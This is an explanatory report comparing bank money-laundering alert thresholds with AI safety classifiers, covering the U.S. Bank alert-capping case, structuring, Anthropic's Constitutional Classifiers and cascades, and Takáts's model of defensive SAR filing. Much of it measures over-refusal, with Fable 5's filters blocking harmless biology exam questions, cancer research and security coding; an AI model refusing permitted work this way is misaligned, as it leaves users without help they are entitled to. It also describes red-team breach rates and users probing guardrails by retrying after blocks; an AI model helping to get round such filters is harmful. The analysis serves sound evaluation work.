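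The team can learn about those by planting harmful test requests written by its own staff. If the guardrail catches all 300 planted requests of one type, it probably misses fewer than 1% of requests like them. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the team needs only hundreds of tests because it doesn't have to search for the harmful requests. The result applies only to that type of request and doesn't measure how often real users send it.

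Banks can replay old cases through their software in a similar way. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, warns that banks get too many alerts when they tune their systems so that no past SAR is "left behind". Under that policy a bank can hardly ever raise a threshold, because a higher one would nearly always miss some old case. The policy also counts a SAR that had no result as much as one that led to a conviction. A guardrail team that insists on catching every test request it has ever collected would have the same problem.

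### How U.S. Bank capped its alerts

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, tested what its alert thresholds were missing, found that they missed a great deal, and stopped testing. This account comes from FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and from a statement of facts by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company agreed was accurate.

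From 2004 the bank's software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of flagging everything above a certain score. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although its business was growing. In internal memos, the bank usually justified this, plausibly, by saying that a separate set of rules found more suspicious activity and deserved the investigators' time. But it also capped the alerts from the six of its 22 rules that produced the most.

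A cap raises the threshold without anyone deciding to raise it, because as transactions increase, an event has to look more suspicious to be among the top 500. The caps depended largely on staffing, and for much of the period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, the bank's report on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice, and the bank investigated fewer than 100. The bank also blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days. A review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

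Meanwhile, staff were testing small samples of events that fell less than 10% short of a threshold. By October 2009 they had tested 47, and 17 of them, or 36%, had led to a SAR. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer misreported the rate to the chief compliance officer as 26%. If the 47 were selected at random, the true rate was very probably between 24% and 50%. The officer warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could use the tests to argue for reviewing more alerts. Several months after a second memo, the bank hired two investigators.

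By November 2011, average SAR rates in U.S. Bank's tests ranged from 30% to 80% across four rules. At the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, about 4% of ordinary alerts led to a SAR. U.S. Bank was therefore ignoring events that were many times more likely to lead to a SAR than the alerts those banks reviewed.

The committee members who set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to handle the extra work. In April 2012 the bank ended the tests. According to the minutes, most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it. Later that year a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered the cap on scored alerts removed. Staff replaced it with a fixed score, chosen so that the software would still produce about 500 alerts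 a month.

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff, and bank officials hid the caps from it. After the OCC took action in 2015, the bank re-examined several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs covering about $719 million. Suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of the SARs, and most of the rest concerned money transfers that the bank had not monitored.

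If each SAR came from one alert, about 9% of the new alerts led to a report. That is well below the 30 to 80% in the earlier tests, probably because those tests looked only at events very close to the threshold. It is about twice the rate at the surveyed banks, though a bank under investigation has good reason to file more reports than it otherwise would.

In February 2018 the parent company accepted a $528 million penalty in return for a two-year deferral of criminal charges. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, $453 million was a forfeiture and $75 million went to the OCC. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of the payment to prosecutors. The law firm Paul, Weiss put the total at $613 million, including the Federal Reserve's penalty, in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into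 Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The case covered the capping of alerts, the unmonitored money transfers, and the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a customer who used it to launder more than $2 billion from illegal payday lending.

In March 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate. It was the first time FinCEN had penalised a bank compliance officer for such failures, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. By then the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts and had spent more than $200 million on improvements.

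U.S. Bank knew for years that its alert caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity, and it hid the caps from its regulator. Every bank has a limited number of analysts, so a temporary backlog would have been easier to defend. The bank's own tests became some of the best evidence against it. That could tempt other banks not to test, although examiners expect them to.

An AI company could unintentionally do the same wherever people review flags. If its staff read the 500 highest-scoring conversations each week and traffic doubles, a conversation will need a higher score to be read, even though nobody has changed a setting.

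### Staying just under the line

A threshold catches fewer criminals once they know where it is. Launderers split up cash to stay below the public $10,000 limit, a practice investigators call structuring or smurfing, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. Launderers can avoid a bank's own lower thresholds the same way. *JevRisk* counts cash deposits of at least $9,000 but less than $10,000, so a launderer who guesses that rule can deposit $8,900. If the bank then lowers the threshold, it will flag more restaurants and shops that legitimately take in that much cash.

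Raising the public limit would reduce paperwork, but launderers could still stay below it. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, doubling both the cash-reporting limit and the $5,000 minimum for SARs would have reduced cash reports by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018. But launderers could then deposit up to $20,000 without triggering a cash report, and past filings don't show how they would respond to the higher limit.

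Banks keep their alert thresholds secret, but employees have helped launderers before and could leak them. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs of a leak at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. If launderers knew a threshold, unusually many transactions should fall just below it and unusually few just above. The researchers estimated the normal pattern by fitting a smooth curve to amounts further from the threshold, then compared it with about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another. They found no sign of smurfing. They also found no significant change in the amounts between the month before the bank dropped one threshold and the same period a year later.

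This is only weak evidence that the threshold stayed secret. In simulations, the method detected smurfing when it affected 0.5% of transactions. When smurfing affected only 0.1%, the method always missed it in the smaller data set and sometimes missed it in the larger one. Redhead estimates that fewer than 0.005% of monitored transactions end in a report, so the method could easily have missed a few launderers who knew the threshold.

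Random below-the-line reviews offer some protection even if a threshold leaks, because a launderer can't be sure that a deposit under the line will go unexamined. Adding up deposits over several weeks also helps, since splitting a sum doesn't change the total.

Guardrails face the same problem, and secrecy protects them less because users see the blocks and can try again far more easily than a launderer can make another $9,000 deposit. Looking at a user's requests together, as banks do with deposits, can make such probing easier to spot.

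## How do AI companies set guardrail thresholds, and how often do they block harmless requests?

A bank guesses where suspicious activity starts and then checks the guess against real cases. An AI company can instead decide what share of ordinary requests it is willing to refuse and set the threshold to match. In Anthropic's research on filters for weapons-related requests, reported refusal rates ranged from about 0.04% to 0.4% of real traffic. These are averages, and the rates vary widely between users. In one test of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the filters blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and none of 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

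### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built an early version of these filters. Staff write a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases them so that the classifier learns to recognize the subject rather than a particular wording. The researchers add machine-written attacks and harmless requests from contractors, then train the classifier, itself a language model, on the whole collection to score new text.

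Without examples of harmless chemistry, a classifier can easily learn to treat any mention of chemistry as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues found the list's permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. Banks have fewer labelled examples to work with, since they seldom learn which of their customers were laundering money. But the classifier's labels only reflect what the constitution's writers had in mind, and invented requests may differ from what real users send.

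In the 2025 design, one classifier scored the user's request and another scored the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if any estimate passed the threshold. Long harmless answers were therefore more likely to be stopped than short ones, because an answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances to get a high score by accident. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), describes a classifier that reduces this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word can't stop an answer. It also describes a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, since some answers make sense only with the request.

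Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds by running each classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and choosing the score at which it refused 0.1% of them. Each classifier then refuses the same share of ordinary conversations, so they can be compared fairly by how many attacks they stop. The 0.1% looks like a judgement about how many refusals users will tolerate. It does not come from weighing the harm of a missed attack against the harm of a mistaken block.

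U.S. Bank also set its threshold by volume, but it kept the same cap on alerts no matter how much its business grew. Anthropic's researchers used volume only once, to choose a threshold score, and then kept that score fixed, so refusals would rise if attacks doubled.

### A cheap filter in front of a careful one

Running an accurate classifier on every request takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a classifier that uses less compute checks every request and passes doubtful ones to a more accurate classifier. Banks do much the same when their software raises alerts and analysts review them.

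The saving is easy to calculate. If the first check costs *c*₁ per request, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of requests, then

average cost per request = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first version of the cascade, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second, more careful model and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the second model's compute as 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first model accounted for more than three-quarters of that, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the average to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

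The first check needs high recall because the second runs only on requests the first has flagged. If the first check catches 99% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. Precision matters much less at the first stage, since a mistaken flag there uses a little computing and doesn't affect the user. Anthropic's researchers therefore set the first threshold of their early cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own collections.

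For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic tried the final version of its two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores live requests without acting on them. Out of every 10,000 requests, the probe passed about 550 to the second stage, and the system flagged 5 for refusal. The second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Analysts at the 19 large US banks surveyed for 2017 cleared a similar share of alerts, about 96%. But every alert takes up an analyst's time, so a bank could not pass one transaction in 18 to its second stage the way Anthropic did with requests.

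By paying analysts to review alerts, the bank gets new evidence. An analyst can open the customer's file or find out that the customer has just sold a house, while the second classifier is given the same conversation as the first. The analyst can also dismiss an alert however high its score. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the first classifier (a probe) always counts for 55% of the final score and the second for 45%.

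A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around the filters. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. This is probably because the probe uses the guarded model's internal activity, while an ordinary classifier has only the text. The result is some reassurance about cascades, but it concerns missed attacks and doesn't show that the two make different mistakes on harmless chemistry questions.

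OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as describing the first stage as a "fast, topical classifier" that decides whether content is related to biology. Only related content goes on to more compute-intensive checks. Recognising biology should be easier than recognising bad intent, so this filter may miss fewer harmful requests. But it will also flag harmless ones, such as students' homework questions about cells, so the second stage must do nearly all the work of separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

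### What the published error rates measure

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their filter. The first, a prototype, withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers but refused far too many ordinary requests. They then built a milder version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with this filter refused over 95% of attacks not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The filter raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

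The 2026 follow-up compared four guardrail designs, all meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious breach" here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
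| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues present the final system as cutting refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from an older classifier with its own constitution, running on different traffic. When the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design for a direct comparison, it refused 0.073%, so the comparable drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the first cascade. Its big advantage is its lower running cost. If the rebuilt design costs about as much to run as the original, the final system's filter adds under 1% to the cost of running the model, down from roughly 24%.

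The evidence that the final system stops more attacks than the rebuilt one is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the rebuilt one. If the two were equally strong, testers would have expected about 3.7 breaches of the final system, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The counts also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the paid programme broke the first cascade more thoroughly than anyone in the programme did, though it took them a lot of effort.

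These refusal rates count every request the filter refused, including those it was right to refuse, so they are upper limits on wrongful blocks rather than false positive rates. When harmful requests are very rare, the limit is close to the actual rate. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day and, as in the earlier invented example, 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests blocks 50,000 a day, and even if it catches all 1,000 harmful ones, it wrongly blocks 49,000. At 0.38%, it would wrongly block about 379,000.

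A weapons filter that refuses 0.05% of all requests mostly refuses people who ask about chemistry and biology. If those subjects make up 1% of traffic and account for all the refusals, the filter refuses 5% of requests about them, and a chemist who sends 20 such requests a day is refused about once a day on average. If refusals were spread evenly across all requests, someone who sends 20 a day would be refused about once every 100 days.

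### Why tests of harmless prompts give much higher rates

Researchers built tests for over-refusal long before companies published rates on real traffic. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never refusing. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 80,000 similar harmless prompts generated by language models. The hardest subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused.

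Prompts like these are useful for finding out what confuses a filter and whether a new version is still confused. They can't tell a company how many of its users it is blocking, because the authors picked them for being hard. Let *t* be the share of harmless traffic that is tricky in this way, *g* the share of tricky prompts that the filter blocks, and *h* the share of ordinary prompts that it blocks. Then

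block rate on harmless traffic = *t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *h*.

A benchmark measures only *g*, the share of tricky harmless prompts that a filter blocks. Suppose one harmless prompt in 1,000 is tricky. Filter A blocks 20% of the tricky prompts and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, or about 0.03% of all harmless traffic. Filter B blocks only 5% of the tricky prompts but 0.1% of the ordinary ones, or about 0.105% of all harmless traffic. Filter B scores four times better on the benchmark but blocks more than three times as many harmless requests.

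The mix of prompts affects how often a filter blocks requests, even without trick questions. Cunningham and colleagues set a filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. The difference was larger for Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 with filters that Anthropic had set cautiously. The company reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but outside testers who gave the model exam questions got much higher rates.

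In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, taking 15 from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked 43 (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls from 93.18% to 55.56% if refusals count as failures, which implies that the filters blocked about 40% of the questions. The article's scores for Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents, imply that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks to Opus 4.8.

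| What Fable 5 was given | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|
| Users' own sessions | under 5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 15% |
| MMLU questions from eight subjects | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | about 40% |
| High-school biology only (from MMLU) | 100% (15 of 15) |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics only (from MMLU) | 0% (0 of 45) |

All of these can be correct. The 36% figure depends on which subjects the tester chose. Half the questions were on biology, chemistry, medicine or virology, and all 43 blocks were in that half. The same filter might have blocked nothing if all eight subjects had come from the humanities.

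The MMLU test's small samples limit what it can show. By the rule of three, 0 blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, which is more than 100 times the 0.05% in Anthropic's shadow deployment. The tester also emphasizes that the filters blocked high-school biology more often than virology, where they blocked 11 of 15. That difference comes from four virology questions that got through. If the two subjects had the same block rate, all four would have been in virology about 5% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. The high block rate for school biology is far too large to be due to chance, and is expected from a model launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

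The session figure is hard to compare with per-request rates because a session contains many requests. If a typical session has 20 and each is equally likely to trigger a filter, then 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. That is in the same range as the 0.38% for the 2025 weapons filter, although Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. Much of the apparent gap of up to 100 times between "under 5%" for Fable 5 and "0.05%" may therefore come from the unit. The session is arguably the better unit for users, because after a block in Anthropic's apps the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

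### How Fable's filters changed after the complaints

Biologists and security researchers complained about Fable 5 within days. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the filters treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello'*. The same report says Fable 5 refused to help a user with a CV for a computer security job. *Cybersecurity Researchers Are Unhappy with Restrictions in Anthropic's Fable* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes two more complaints. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said the model rejected anything even indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model, and suspected that the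 filter looked for keywords.

The keyword theory is doubtful, because the MMLU tester put 15 computer security questions to Fable 5 and none was blocked, although they must have been full of the relevant vocabulary. The filter may have reacted to Suiche's request for code, since the exam questions covered concepts. Complaints like these can show that a kind of mistake happens but not how often, because people who were never blocked had nothing to post.

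Anthropic acted fastest on the filter for AI development work, which had been weakening answers without notice to users. It apologised and made the filter visible, but told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop that category of refusals entirely.

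The cybersecurity filter got stricter before it got looser. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Fable 5 went offline because of an export ban and returned in July. It came back with a new classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Whether such a block counts as a mistake depends on how the company classifies the request. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, which professionals do legitimately every day. It doesn't aim to block benign uses such as debugging, so the extra blocks in July were errors by its own standard. The fourth category is low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to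 allow many of these but deliberately blocks "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin, like the one it uses for biology.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked inside and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Retraining on finer rules can teach a classifier to separate a question about lab results from one about growing a virus, whereas only raising the threshold would have let through more harmless and dangerous requests alike. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous material but gave no figure for recall, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better sorting and how much from accepting more risk.

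Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which probably refers to the August improvement rather than a further one. For cybersecurity, Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was more capable. This fits the formula for setting thresholds, since a missed request does more damage when the model is stronger. The company still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but the filters triggered more readily than those on the less capable Opus 5.

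Anthropic's own benchmark table shows how much filters can lower a model's score on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use, has looser filters. According to paddo, Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Comparing one model under stricter and looser filters is a clean way to measure their effect on performance, and other developers could do the same.

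The current version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The safeguards are as robust as before, according to Anthropic. If both claims are right, the classifiers have become more accurate.

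If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, an overall fall of 55% means that about three-quarters of them were for cybersecurity. This estimate is approximate because the figures are rounded, but it is consistent with Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which as of September lists biology among the filters with the lowest false positive rates and does not list cybersecurity. If users kept asking similar questions, a fall of 85% followed by one of 40% would leave about 9% of the biology blocks there were at launch.

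Anthropic has published the percentage reductions but not the underlying rate, so it is unclear what 9% amounts to in absolute terms. A drop from 4% of sessions to 1.8% and a drop from 0.4% to 0.18% are both 55% reductions, but they would matter very differently to users. Neither kind of figure seems to be public for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Banks' data has faults, but banks do count alerts and reports in absolute numbers.

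Fable 5's filters triggered in about 5% of cases at launch. Zvi Mowshowitz defended them in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic would not have released the model without them, so users would have gotten Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. He still wanted the rate to fall to 1% and then 0.1%.

This is a good argument for the average user, and the fallback strengthens it. A user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses less than one who gets none, so C_false, the loss from a mistaken flag, is smaller and the company can justify a lower threshold. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier to begin with. The argument is much weaker for a biologist. Someone whose requests nearly all went to Opus gained almost nothing from Fable 5's release,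 and the 5% average would not have shown this because it mostly reflects other people's work.

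## Why do banks over-report, and does the evidence bear the theory out?

A US bank risks a fine if it misses a launderer, but loses little more than the time it takes to write the report if it reports an innocent customer. Banks therefore have good reason to file when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts showed that this can hurt investigators as well as customers, because very large fines can make banks report so much that the reports no longer help identify suspects. There is plenty of testimony that banks file to protect themselves, but much less evidence that pressure has made their reports useless. The most careful study, from Italy, found that pressure produced more good reports as well as more bad ones.

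### Filing to be safe

Over-reporting is usually called defensive filing. William Fox, FinCEN's director in 2005, described it as reporting a transaction that "really is not suspicious", and said everyone knew it was happening. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, write that compliance officers at several banks talk of "cover-my-ass reports". Takáts mentions one report that wrongly linked Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, to money laundering.

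The incentive has hardly changed since. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo, says that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too many reports and doubts that anyone ever will (Butler, *More SARs, not better ones*, 2026).

Over-reporting probably has causes besides fear of fines. *It is best to say nothing at all*, an interview study of compliance staff at British financial firms, found widespread misunderstanding of the law against tipping off customers and named it as an apparent root cause. Staff who wrongly believe they can't ask a customer about a payment presumably report some payments that a short conversation would have explained.

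### How a fine can be too low or too high

Takáts's model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may or may not be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a high or low signal that is usually right but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report. It can't pass on the signal, because a short form doesn't have room for everything the staff know about a customer. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent transaction.

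If the fine is very small, the bank saves money by not monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring worthwhile, and the bank reports transactions with high signals. But some transactions with low signals are laundering too, so not reporting them risks a fine. If the fine is large enough, the bank reports those as well. The government then knows no more than it would with no reports, because it can't tell which signals were high. Takáts calls this "crying wolf".

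The limits on a useful fine follow from the bank's costs. Let α be the probability that a transaction is laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. Filing a report costs the bank *c*, and monitoring a transaction costs it *m*. The government gains ρ*h* from each successful prosecution, and investigating a transaction with probability *I* costs it *kI*². The probability of a high signal is

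H = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ),

and the probability that a transaction with a low signal is laundering is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (1 − H).

If the bank reports only high signals, the government does best to investigate unreported transactions with probability I₀ = β₀ρ*h* / 2*k*. The smallest fine that keeps the bank monitoring, F∗, and the largest fine that doesn't make it report everything, F∗∗, are then

F∗ = (H*c* + *m*) / (αδI₀)

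F∗∗ = *c* / (β₀I₀).

F∗ is the average cost of monitoring and reporting, divided by the probability that this work saves the bank from a fine. F∗∗ is the cost of one more report, divided by the probability that the government would catch the bank failing to report a low-signal transaction that was laundering.

Suppose 1 transaction in 100 is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A prosecution is worth 1,000, *k* is 100, a report costs 1 and monitoring costs 0.5. The signal is high for 10.8% of transactions. Of these, 8.3% are laundering, so the government investigates about 42% of high-signal transactions. Only 0.11% of low-signal transactions are laundering, so the government investigates 0.56% of that group.

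Monitoring and reporting cost the bank 0.608 per transaction on average and prevent a fine about 5 times in 100,000, so the break-even fine, F∗, is about 12,050. Not reporting a low-signal transaction leads to a fine about 6.3 times in a million, so the bank will report those transactions too once the fine is above F∗∗, about 159,130.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted |
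|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,350 | Doesn't monitor or report | 5% |
| About 12,050 to 159,130 | Monitors and reports high signals | About 38% |
| Above about 159,130 | Monitors and reports everything | 5% |

For fines between 1,350 and 12,050, the model doesn't settle. When the bank reports nothing, the government investigates 5% of all transactions, about nine times the rate at which it would otherwise check unreported ones. A fine of only 1,350 is then enough to make the bank start monitoring. But once the bank sends useful reports, the government mostly stops checking unreported transactions, so the bank has less reason to keep monitoring.

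A fine above the upper limit is worse than no fine. The government prosecutes the same 5% of laundering in both cases, but with the high fine the bank also pays for monitoring and a large number of reports. Takáts concludes that a regulator who is unsure of the right fine should rather set it too low than too high.

No real bank reports everything, so the realistic worry is that over-reporting makes the average report less informative. The model also assumes that the government uses reports to choose whom to investigate. But detectives often search the database for a known suspect, and even ten thousand pointless reports about other people barely hinder that search. Over-reporting does the most damage where someone has to read reports as they arrive and decide which ones to pursue.

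### Lower fines, or a fee for every report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines. Regulators could also promise banks with a good reporting record a set period without fines. This would reassure the banks, and regulators would keep the power to fine.

The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. If a prosecution is worth 2,000 instead of 1,000, the government investigates unreported transactions twice as often, so both limits on the fine halve, to about 6,030 and 79,570. A fine of 100,000 that used to work well now makes the bank report everything. Takáts therefore thinks the United States made an understandable mistake when it raised fines after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The argument depends on the government looking harder for cases that banks missed. If it only reads the reports it gets, the bank's risk of a fine doesn't rise with the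 harm, and there is no reason to cut the fine.

The second remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every extra report makes the others slightly less informative, but the bank that files it doesn't bear that harm. A fee makes the bank take the harm into account. The government could return the money to the industry, for instance in proportion to each bank's deposits, and a bank would still save money by filing fewer weak reports.

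A fee may be necessary because some fine works only if F∗ is no higher than F∗∗. That requires

*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

In the example, if monitoring costs more than 7.92 times as much as a report, any fine large enough to keep the bank monitoring is also large enough to make it report everything. Banks complain about the cost of writing reports, but that cost is what stops them from filing on every slight doubt.

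### When software writes the reports

The cost of reporting is now likely to fall. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents that identify the likely type of crime, gather outside information, draft the SAR and check it against the rules before a human investigator reviews it. They call report-writing a costly "bottleneck" and say their system writes reports much faster. Takáts warned in 2006 that cheaper reporting could lead banks to cry wolf, and suggested that governments respond with higher fees.

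Butler, drawing on practical experience, also predicts a surge in filings over the next two to four years. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens with AI, and banks would already rather file than miss something. A few banks could cause most of the surge, because the top four file more SARs in a day than 80% of the others file in ten years.

In the worked example, if software cuts the cost of a report from 1 to 0.05 and monitoring still costs 0.5, F∗ is about 10,020. That is above F∗∗, which is about 7,960, so no fine works. A fee of 0.95 per report would restore the old range of workable fines.

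AI may make monitoring cheaper too. If both costs fall by 90%, the fines that work range from about 1,205 to 15,910. A regulator who kept the fine at 50,000, well inside the old range, would then get a report on everything. Cheaper compliance would therefore be a reason to review the fines even if nothing else changed.

A better signal would help. If AI raised the signal's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the range would widen to about 22,150 to 708,000, and the government would prosecute about 76% of laundering. (Takáts writes that a more precise signal lowers F∗, but the formula gives a higher F∗ here.) So it matters whether banks use the new software's savings to understand customers better or to report more of them.

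It is hard to say how close real banks are to the point where no fine works. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the Bank Policy Institute's survey average of 21.41 hours of work per SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. Banks have an interest in a high figure, and the two figures may not count the same work. The cost shares from GAO's 2020 audit (83% for monitoring and investigation, 7% for completing and filing reports) allow a rough check. If each alert counts as one transaction in the model and 4% of alerts lead to a SAR, monitoring one alert costs about 0.47 times as much as filing one report, very close to the example's ratio of 0.5. On those numbers, software would have to cut the cost of a report by about 94%, with no savings on monitoring, before every possible fine failed. This result depends heavily on α and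 δ, though, and their real values are unknown.

### Did it happen in the United States?

Takáts tested the theory on US figures from about 1996 to 2004. All the available measures of fines rose steeply. Fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines for missing SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while researchers estimated that laundering had stayed at roughly 8% of GDP.

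This is the pattern the theory predicts, but it comes from one country over less than a decade. Prosecutions began to fall two years before the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that tightened the rules, and three years before FinCEN issued its first fines for missing SARs. Prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after September 2001. SARs also help convict people of fraud and other crimes, which don't appear in a count of money-laundering cases. And GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009) reported that the use of SARs was increasing, which is evidence against the idea that they had lost their value.

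The rise in reports is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* found that filings after the Patriot Act were 55% above their earlier trend. But the rules expanded in those years to cover more kinds of business, including casinos and money transmitters, and Takáts attributes most of the growth in total filings to that expansion.

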